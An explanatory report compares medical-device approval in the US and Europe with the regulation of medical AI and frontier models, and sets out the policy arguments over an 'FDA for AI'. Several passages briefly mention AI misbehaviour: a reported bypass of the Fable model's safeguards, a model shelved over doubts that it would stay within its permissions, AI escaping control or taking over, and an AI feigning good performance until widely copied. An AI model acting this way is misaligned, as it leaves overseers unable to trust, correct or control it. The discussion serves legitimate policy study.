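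Stern found little connection between the length of the delay and the novelty of the device, so the FDA probably didn't need the time to understand unfamiliar technology. More likely, neither the agency nor the company knew what evidence the application should contain. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the Smith School of Business' summary of a talk by Stern, reports that approval times for later companies fell by about 40% after the FDA published formal guidance on nine types of device.

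An agency can therefore speed up some approvals without accepting weaker evidence. The FDA usually publishes specific requirements when it moves a device from Class III to Class II, so clearer instructions may account for part of the growth in new products that Rogers attributes to lighter review.

### Hips, mesh and the 510(k) route

The worst failures under light review involved implants that the FDA had treated as variations on older products. In 2005 it cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, without a clinical trial. In many patients, metal particles from the joint damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the hip in August 2010, after data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. By then surgeons around the world had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips,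 including a related version that resurfaces the joint instead of replacing it. The FDA required premarket approval for the resurfacing version and never granted it.

The FDA took longer to remove vaginal mesh from the market. In 2002 it cleared the first mesh specifically for treating pelvic organ prolapse (when the womb or bladder drops out of place) because the mesh resembled older surgical mesh. Some women suffered severe pain or bleeding when the mesh wore through the vaginal wall. The FDA issued warnings in 2008 and 2011, moved mesh for this use into Class III in 2016, and ordered the last two manufacturers to stop selling it in 2019.

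Women filed more than 100,000 lawsuits over mesh implants, and Johnson & Johnson agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to American hip implant patients. The makers could be sued from the start in both cases, but the threat of lawsuits did not prevent the injuries. Years can pass before a company sees enough claims to change its behaviour.

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, whether 510(k) clearance protected patients and encouraged innovation. In 2011 the institute's committee advised replacing the clearance process, because most of the older devices used for comparison had never had a safety review. The comparison also screened out very few devices. Of the submissions with new technological features that the FDA decided between 2005 and 2007, it found 99.5% equivalent to an older device, according to the National Academies.

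The committee did not think there was a public health crisis, but the records of accidents were too poor for it to be confident either way. The committee also could not tell whether the route helped or hindered innovation. FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that both the FDA and the industry disagreed with the recommendation, and companies still use 510(k) clearance.

This verdict helps explain Rogers' results for simple devices. If 510(k) review did not test safety, ending it would not make ventilator tubing much more dangerous. The hips and mesh show the danger of a different change, which is clearing a device by comparison with an existing one when it might otherwise have needed premarket approval.

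### Europe's stricter regulation

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its paperwork. French regulators stopped sales in 2010, and the company went bankrupt. Surprise inspections were more likely than longer trials to catch this fraud, because PIP could have used the proper gel in the trials.

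In 2017 the European Union adopted a regulation that required more clinical evidence for implants, tightened supervision of notified bodies, and made companies recertify their existing devices under the new rules. Grennan and Town, writing for the London School of Economics, called the new clinical requirements "a step in the right direction", at least based on the evidence from stents.

About 20 notified bodies were ready to re-certify devices when the new rules took effect in May 2021, compared with more than 70 under the old rules. In 2023 the EU, fearing shortages, gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. Children's heart specialists warned that companies were withdrawing products with few buyers, such as special catheters for newborns.

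We don't have a reliable count of the devices that Europe lost. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports until 2026. The review describes a newer economic model based on patents. A patent's term starts when a company files it, so longer certification leaves less time to sell the device without competition. In the model, three more years of protection for Class III devices would increase development for the European market by about 13%. This supports the companies' argument that delay discourages them, but it is a prediction about patent policy, not a measurement of the regulation's effects.

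*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* reports that many medical software start-ups lack the knowledge to comply and have to pay for expertise. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, including by ending the five-year limit on certificates. The proposal would still require certification before sale, so it would not return Europe to the system that Grennan and Town studied.

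### When lighter review was safe

Lighter review worked best for devices whose failures were already familiar. When the FDA chose Class II devices to exempt in 1998, it looked for types with no reported deaths in previous years and well-understood requirements for safe use. It also wanted any change in the device to be easy for users to notice or unlikely to add risk. Ventilator tubing, for example, fits these criteria well.

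Regulators need to know how a new model can fail, and the age of its category is only a rough guide to that. Surgeons had used metal-on-metal hips since the 1960s, so by 2005 the type was well past Rogers' 30-year mark, but that experience did not show how the ASR's design would wear.

Lighter review also depends on companies being able to pay for the harm they cause. Johnson & Johnson could afford billions of dollars in settlements, but PIP went bankrupt. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to inspect the product and charge more if it is dangerous. This would work only if the insurer could estimate the likely damage and afford to cover it.

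Finally, someone has to notice the harm early enough to limit it. Registries revealed the problem with the ASR hip because they recorded which implant each patient had received and whether it needed replacing. Grennan and Town calculated that if doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, stents would need no testing beyond the old European requirements, and the total benefit from stents would rise by up to 18%.

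Even a perfect registry works only for bounded harm, though, because it can protect later patients but not the first ones.

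## How strictly is AI regulated, compared with a medical device?

American law mostly regulates AI according to what a company sells it for, not how capable it is. A program that looks for signs of a collapsed lung on chest X-rays needs FDA clearance before hospitals can buy it. ChatGPT will discuss chest pain with anyone, but OpenAI didn't need the FDA's permission to release it. Frontier models in general need no federal approval to be released.

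### When software counts as a medical device

US law defines a medical device as a product "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A company can try to stay outside that definition by declaring a different purpose. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask questions about them. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to company figures reported by KALW (2026). OpenAI says the new product is meant to support medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

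The FDA doesn't have to accept that description. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile point out that the agency can also consider a product's design, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about its use. People will ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI does nothing to stop them, diagnosis is one of the product's intended uses, regardless of what OpenAI writes on its website.

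This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it would be hard to limit to one product. OpenAI knows that people also ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms, so the same argument could classify every general chatbot as a medical device. Because the product's advertising doesn't mention safeguards, Martin and Peile also infer that it has none, but the omission is weak evidence of how the product behaves.

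Other countries may define medical devices differently. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in Britain or the EU at launch because it had to meet more regulatory requirements there. In *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, Pye (2026) expected British regulators to treat it as a device.

### Exemptions for doctors' software and fitness trackers

Congress exempted some software for health professionals in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, a program has to meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

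- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or continuous readings such as a heart trace.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
- It explains the basis for its recommendations well enough for the professional to check them.

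The FDA used to regulate most programs that gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options. Since January 2026 it has chosen not to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is medically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The guidance illustrates the new boundary with pairs of similar products:

| The FDA does not enforce device rules | The FDA regulates it as a device |
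|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the scan to produce the findings |
| Suggests treatment for long-term lower back pain | Suggests treatment for back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death in the 90 days after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation from near-live measurements |

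The pairs depend partly on the kind of data and partly on how much time the doctor has. A doctor with a week to plan treatment can check a program's reasoning, but one treating an emergency probably can't. This is a sensible way to sort products by risk, and it would probably have caught the well-known failure of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of American hospitals used the model without the FDA having cleared it. One evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

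A chatbot for patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, because Congress limited it to software for professionals. The FDA's guidance treats software that advises patients as a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk types. The law is therefore stricter in principle when the user has no medical training. But a company can avoid the rules by saying that its chatbot isn't for medical use, an option that a company selling a scan reader to radiologists doesn't have.

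Fitness trackers have their own exemption, which the FDA widened in January 2026. A wearable may now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose without review if the maker sells it only for wellness. It must work from outside the body, and it must not guide treatment or replace an FDA-authorised device. If it shows figures that look like clinical measurements, the maker must have validated them. The FDA had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, the fitness-band maker, arguing that measuring blood pressure is inherently a way of diagnosing disease.

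The FDA made both changes without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) welcomed the clearer rules but found some of them confusing. For example, the rules let a tracker suggest that its owner see a doctor, but not explain that the reading was abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger also wondered whether the agency had put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are lawyers who advise device companies, so they had little reason to exaggerate that concern.

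### How much evidence medical AI needs

Most of the AI that the FDA does review takes the lighter route. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list up to June 2026:

| Route | Authorisations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
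| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

The 510(k) share for all types of device was 82% in 2017, so AI products are even less likely than other devices to face a full review. This is partly because three-quarters of them are radiology products, and companies in that field have many older products to use for comparison. Companies also start using new categories quickly. Of the 40 De Novo decisions, 22 created a category that other companies then used, and the agency has since granted 181 clearances in those categories. It authorised 335 AI products in 2025, up from 18 in 2016.

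Clearance rarely requires proof that patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025, and linked only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure, and in three it was something that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

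The true number is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues took their trials from links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a company ran later or left out of its application. But even if the search found only one relevant trial in ten, about 2% of devices would have been tested for their effect on patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that the FDA's oversight was poor. They also cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were linked to a recall, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

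Companies complain that the FDA is too strict. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearHealth, says that a chest X-ray program made by Harrison.ai may report 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States. DermaSensor, a skin cancer detector for family doctors, reached Europe and Australia three years before the United States. These limits and delays are false rejections only if the products work as well as their makers believe. Permission abroad doesn't show that the X-ray program is reliable for all 124 findings.

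Both complaints can be true. A company has to do regulatory work for each use it wants to claim, and that work may not show whether patients live longer.

FDA clearance for medical software can be narrow. UpDoc makes software that talks to people with type 2 diabetes and helps them adjust their medication, following a treatment plan that a health professional has already set. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, and the company calls it the first device software in which patients talk to a large language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). OpenAI needed no clearance for ChatGPT, which can discuss diabetes and every other disease.

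### Proposals for medical AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices built on generative AI, which produces new text or images instead of choosing from fixed outputs. Its discussion paper would rank each function by how far it directs or replaces a human decision and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

A company can't test every question that a patient might ask, so the paper bases its proposed tests on how medical schools train doctors. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), a product would first take something like a medical licensing exam, which would test clinical knowledge, reasoning, and whether the product recognises danger and calls for human help. It would then undergo a trial in realistic conditions, which might mean running it alongside clinicians without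 affecting their patients. The pass mark might be the performance of a median clinician.

That would be a demanding test for most software, but it may be too lenient for a product with millions of users. A mediocre doctor's blind spots affect only that doctor's patients, while a chatbot with a blind spot may give the same bad advice to everyone who asks the same question. Babic's objection about heart-rate apps, that regulators overlook small harms spread over many people, applies here too.

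The paper doesn't change any rules. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the paper doesn't settle which AI functions count as devices, which is the question that matters most for ChatGPT Health. The paper also keeps the FDA focused on the finished product. Device makers would have to evaluate their own products, while the developer of the underlying model could choose whether to give the agency any information. A company could therefore build a reviewed diabetes program and an unreviewed general chatbot on the same model.

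In its paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, as Covington notes. Britain is already moving in that direction. In September 2026 the MHRA, the country's medicines and devices regulator, released an independent commission's advice, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The commission's ideas include provisional licences for medical AI. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The evidence from stents suggests that such a scheme would work only if hospitals recorded what happened to patients.

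The American Medical Association objects to companies avoiding regulation simply by declaring that a product has no medical purpose, as chatbot makers do. It wants oversight that rises with risk, and its chief executive, John Whyte, has asked Congress to make the FDA clarify which health AI products are devices and which are for wellness. The association's proposal would extend device rules to more products.

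Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wants a separate system for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he would neither regulate these tools as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. AEI's earlier article *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* warned that treating advanced tools as devices could keep them out of electronic patient records, where they might be most useful. Hospitals can monitor the tools they build, which makes those tools better candidates for lighter review than products sold to strangers, but a system for them would not address consumer chatbots.

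In Europe the dispute is about medical AI falling under two sets of rules. Most diagnostic software already needs a certificate from a notified body under the EU's device regulation. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements on matters such as data quality, record keeping and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements for products like medical devices until as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the requirements would no longer apply directly. Medical AI would still need certification, so the move would mainly remove duplication.

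### The American dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Frontier models raise a different problem because nobody sells them for a single purpose. In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Support for mandatory review had already been growing in Washington for some weeks.

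The White House soon retreated. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI in May, but withdrew the draft hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their competition with China. The draft had already made review voluntary. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period for government review from 90 days, the FDA's usual time for a 510(k) application, to 30. It also added a clause stating that nothing in the order authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models.

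The order did create part of what an approval system would need. It directed the National Security Agency and other federal bodies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a score above which a model qualifies for review. Cyberattacks are relatively easy to test because it is clear whether a model has broken into a system. The article in Just Security criticises the order for relying on consent, which a reckless developer can refuse. Its author works for Mike Posner, who had proposed mandatory review, but the criticism doesn't depend on that connection.

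#### The withdrawal of Claude Fable

Within weeks, the government stopped the sale of a frontier model anyway. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. American export law can treat sharing a technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic found the restriction so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone.

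According to the Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval for AI, another private company had raised concerns about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and been assured it was safe. The government then justified the restriction with verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation. Anthropic negotiated in private, and Fable returned some weeks later with new guardrails that limited what it could do. OpenAI also delayed its 5.6 model, reportedly at the White House's request.

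Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI." He objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers" before a company could release a model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Cato calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than a formal one. The FDA must give reasons tied to specific risks and has only the powers Congress grants it, whereas Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no clear route of appeal. This criticism of the procedure is persuasive. Cato's further claim, that companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse voluntary tests, is weaker because it generalises from one episode in which Anthropic said it had cooperated.

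The Fable episode also shows that the American government can stop an AI release, as it did within weeks. But the law it used was written to keep technology from foreign rivals, and would be a poor tool against a model that was just as dangerous in American hands.

#### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The accord's commitments are voluntary. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

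An outside auditor resembles one of Europe's notified bodies, except that nothing in the American deadlines makes a release depend on the auditor's agreement.

### Rules for frontier models in Europe, the states and China

The EU has the broadest law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't need permission to release the model, whereas the FDA can block a medical device before sale. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, much as the FDA can recall a device.

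California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. A risk is catastrophic under the law if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

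Britain's HSE uses a similar number of deaths for large industrial accidents, but it also limits how likely such an accident may be. California lets each developer choose its own limit. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies that must follow the strictest parts of the law, which all have revenues above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million. Neither state can block a model's release for failing a safety test. Even these duties may not last, because in December 2025 Trump signed an order that, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

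China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a safety assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, a chatbot needs this registration before launch. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and sets pass marks. For example, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The second limit is meant to prevent models from being so cautious that they are useless.

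Much of this testing concerns political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass even if it were very good at cyberattacks. The rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, although a model could escape human control before it was released. China's system shows that a government can make companies wait for permission to launch a chatbot, but it is much weaker evidence that registration protects people from a catastrophe.

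### Are sandwiches more regulated than AI?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI risk, have complained that America regulates sandwiches more than AI. In Tegmark's version, a health inspector who finds rats in a shop's kitchen can stop it from selling sandwiches, but no inspector can stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI system.

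The comparison is right about the legal powers. An American sandwich shop needs a permit before it opens, and a local inspector can close it immediately if the kitchen is dangerous. No US law written for frontier models gives an agency equivalent power over them. The shop's owner can also read the food code beforehand and knows what to fix to reopen, an advantage Anthropic lacked in June.

But the inspector approves only the kitchen. A shop can invent a new filling and sell it the same day without testing it on anyone, so sandwiches face nothing like premarket approval unless they contain a new additive, which would need the FDA's permission. The sandwich slogan also leaves out the rules that do apply to AI, including device law, European and state laws, and ordinary lawsuits. According to Rock Health's *Doctor Who?*, a Florida man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised waiting when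 the symptoms came from a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. If a court accepts the claim, AI companies could face something like doctors' malpractice liability.

Counting rules is a bad way to measure strictness. The Government Accountability Office found in 2005 that federal inspectors visited makers of packaged open-faced meat sandwiches every day, but visited makers of closed ones about once every five years, because two agencies divided the work by the number of slices of bread. Food law is itself uneven, so the number of rules for sandwiches is a poor guide to how many AI needs.

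A comparison with medical devices is more useful because it separates testing from the power to refuse. The table describes the position in the United States in December 2026:

| | Class III device | Medical AI software that counts as a device | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests it before release | The maker, usually in patients, to standards the FDA accepts | The maker, often on existing scans or records | The developer, with government testing if it agrees |
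| Who can veto release | The FDA | The FDA, usually by refusing 510(k) clearance | No agency under a law written for AI, though the White House stopped Fable with export controls |
| What happens after harm | The maker must report it and the FDA can withdraw approval, but patients often can't sue over the approved design | The maker must report it and may have to recall the product, and patients can sue | Victims can sue, and California requires large developers to report critical incidents, but no federal law for AI provides for a recall |

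## Should AI face the same approval rules, looser ones or stricter ones?

People draw three lessons for AI from the history of drugs, devices and nuclear power. Some conclude that AI needs approval rules at least as strict as those for drugs. Others expect such rules to cause more deaths than they prevent. A third group would regulate most technologies lightly and keep strict rules for the few that could do unbounded harm.

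### The parity argument

1. A company has to show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it.
2. Advanced AI could do more harm than any drug.
3. A more dangerous technology should have to pass at least as strict a test.
4. Therefore, AI companies should have to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it.

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, called for an AI approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said on a podcast that a drug company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least the same requirement, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The largest AI developers could afford that cost, but it would shut out most start-ups, as premarket approval seems to have kept newcomers out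 of device markets.

Hinton does not want to stop AI. A fuller Chinese account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), reports that he compared regulation to a steering wheel as well as a brake. He wanted to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show why a system is safe enough, instead of leaving society to find out afterwards where it is dangerous.

Max Tegmark defended a similar rule in Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate recorded in 2025. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed him. They debated a public statement that called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public supported it.

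Ball's first objection was that nobody could define superintelligence in a law without banning useful systems too. An AI that solved every open problem in mathematics and wrote better code than any human might be harmless. Tegmark answered that the law only had to define the harms society would not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons. A company would then have to convince independent experts that its system wouldn't cause those harms.

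That answer works for a rule about releasing models but helps less with a ban on development, as Lorica (2026) points out in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. If a law banned AI that improves itself, for example, it might not be clear whether the ban covered a company that used a coding agent to speed up its own training software.

#### What would a company have to prove?

Ball also argued that regulators rarely ask companies to prove a negative. Aviation officials check that an aircraft's turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards, but they don't require proof that it will never crash. Tegmark replied that a company could give a probability instead, as reactor designers do when they calculate that a meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

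Reactor designers have failure rates to work from, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI system that might escape human control. The developer of an advanced model might therefore be unable to show that it is safe, even if it is, and the approval rule would work as a ban. Tegmark would accept that result for superintelligence, as would many people who think it could kill everyone. But they would be asking for something stricter than drug regulation, because companies know how to run a drug trial.

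The third step of the argument also leaves out how much easier a drug is to test than an AI system. A greater danger is a reason to demand more evidence, but it doesn't give regulators a way to get it.

#### Would the rule stay narrow?

A drug has a few intended uses, while a general AI model has thousands. Ball expected an AI regulator to acquire broad powers that industries threatened by AI would use to block competition. He said he would not worry much about a law that made the Supreme Court vote only on whether a new model was likely to take over the world, and he expected the justices to clear every model. But a panel that included trade unions and had to consider job losses might block a model that was good for the country.

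Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said he would be happy to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the US government. On this point the two were much closer than the debate's title suggests, though Ball still opposed the law.

Ball also doubted that a company would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. His view has some recent support. IT之家 reports that OpenAI shelved its latest model in 2026, after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. But a company can only hold back a model whose faults it has found, and Tegmark pointed out that the makers of thalidomide did not know what their drug would do.

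### The over-caution argument

1. Fear of accidents led governments to slow down nuclear power and new medicines, and this cost more lives than it saved.
2. Similar fears and similar institutions will shape the rules for AI.
3. Therefore, AI rules will probably cost more lives than they save.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), argues that anti-nuclear activists in the 1970s and 1980s, who were certain they were saving the world, helped to cause climate change. By driving up the cost of reactors, he says, they made the world more dependent on fossil fuels. Alexander adds the examples of ethics boards that delay medical research and planning rules that make housing scarce.

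The first step of the argument is partly true. Coal is far deadlier than nuclear power, but nobody knows how many more reactors would have been built under looser rules. The evidence that drug approval was too slow is much stronger for the 1960s than for today.

The examples are also selective. Counting only the cases where caution was a mistake makes it seem that caution is always a mistake. Alexander lists leaded petrol, ozone-damaging refrigerants and thalidomide as technologies that went badly, and people who wanted earlier controls on these were right.

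Even a fair count of past cases would not settle how to regulate a technology whose potential harm is unbounded. Suppose that strict rules delayed 100 technologies and each delay caused 10,000 deaths, a million in all. If the rules also stopped one technology that would have killed all eight billion people alive, they would have been worth having, even though they did harm in 100 cases out of 101. The argument that rules are too cautious is therefore strongest against rules aimed at ordinary harms. Alexander thinks Aaronson was mainly objecting to people who would ban AI because it might spread misinformation. The economist John Cochrane has likewise criticised attempts to regulate AI's effects on democracy and jobs in advance, arguing that nobody foresaw what the printing press or the internet would do.

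#### Can governments do better than companies?

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) gives a different reason for expecting bad rules: politicians have little incentive to look beyond their own country and term of office. In the discussion below the post, Tabarrok argued that companies are better at taking the future into account. A farmer about to retire avoids exhausting the soil in the last season because that would lower the price of the farm, while an elected official about to leave office has nothing similar to sell.

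This works for soil because the buyer can inspect it and the damage falls on the farm. An AI company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, however many other people are hurt. Tabarrok accepted that companies' incentives are badly wrong in some important ways, and said the question was whether governments could improve them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the post ignored what supporters of AI regulation believe, which is that regulation often goes wrong but leaving the most advanced AI unregulated would be even more dangerous. He compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. The comparison is fair only if unregulated AI is that dangerous, which is still in dispute.

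### The scale argument

1. When a technology's harm is bounded, society can recover, compensate victims and change the rules, and the benefits of most technologies outweigh their failures.
2. When the harm is unbounded, society can do none of these things.
3. Some future AI systems could do unbounded harm.
4. Therefore, governments should be permissive about most technologies, including most AI, and strict about those systems.

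Tegmark made this argument too. He said that learning from mistakes worked well for fire and cars. People invented the car, many died, and governments later required seat belts. But he noted that no country lets supermarkets sell hydrogen bombs and waits for harm before regulating them. Tegmark would keep learning from mistakes with self-driving cars and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and apply the strict approach to superintelligence.

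Alexander agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power and would have accepted one or two more Chernobyls in exchange for cheap, clean energy. He reaches a different conclusion about AI by comparing technologies to bets.

#### How much to stake on a good bet

Imagine a gambler with $1,000 who can bet any amount on repeated coin tosses at even odds. The gambler guesses right 75% of the time, so each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average. Over five tosses, staking everything each time gives the highest average result, about $7,600. But the gambler has a 24% chance of winning all five bets and ending with $32,000, and a 76% chance of ending with nothing. After 50 such bets, the chance of having any money left is about one in 1.8 million.

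The Kelly criterion, a rule named after the physicist John Kelly, gives the stake that makes money grow fastest over the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* each time, a win multiplies the money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The average growth of the logarithm of the money is:

0.75 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.25 × ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* is 0.75 − 0.25, or one half.

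| Share staked each time | Average after five bets | Median after five bets | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $1,802 | $1,831 | 10% |
| Half | $3,052 | $2,531 | 14% |
| Three-quarters | $4,915 | $2,345 | 8% |
| Everything | $7,594 | $0 | Certain ruin |

Alexander thinks that science and technology are excellent bets, and that society should keep making them as long as it doesn't stake everything. In his view, developing a technology that could destroy the world does stake everything. If humanity tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, some people would die in accidents and everyone else would be much richer. If it tried ten like AI at the same odds, its chance of surviving all ten would be one in 1,024.

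This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of even odds. If each technology had a 5% chance of ending civilisation, which is the median AI researcher's estimate for AI, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60%. In the debate, Ball put the risk that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01%. At that level, the chance of surviving all ten would be 99.9%.

#### Objections to the comparison

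The Kelly rule is best only for someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same. A gambler who valued the millionth dollar as much as the first should stake everything every time, accepting almost certain ruin for a tiny chance of a huge fortune. Few people would want a government to treat human survival that way. But the logarithmic rule would forbid any chance of total loss, however small, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Alexander accepts some risk of disaster, noting that the first vaccination was worth trying even though it carried a tiny risk of creating a deadly germ. The betting example gives a reason to treat ruin differently from other losses, but it doesn't establish how small a chance of ruin is acceptable.

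A second objection is that developers can build AI in small steps. A chess program, an image generator and a chatbot were separate bets, and none of them risked everything. The Kelly rule would then favour raising the stakes gradually as the bets paid off. This is a good argument against stopping all AI research, but it assumes that people will notice a loss in time to judge whether the next bet is dangerous. Alexander fears that a faulty AI might pretend to work well until there were millions of copies.

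Finally, refusing a technology also carries risk. If other disasters had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation this century, and AI would prevent all of them, building AI with a 5% chance of catastrophe would be safer. Alexander accepts part of this argument, and finds the idea of never building advanced AI depressing. A country that refuses to build it also can't make others refuse. Tegmark answered that China's leaders would never allow a company to build something that might overthrow them, but that is a guess about what a government would do under pressure.

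#### Taleb's version

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and four co-authors argue more generally in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that whoever proposes a technology should have to prove its safety only when the harm could spread across the whole world and could not be reversed. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough for everything else. Most versions of the precautionary principle tell governments to be careful whenever a harm is uncertain, which could block almost anything.

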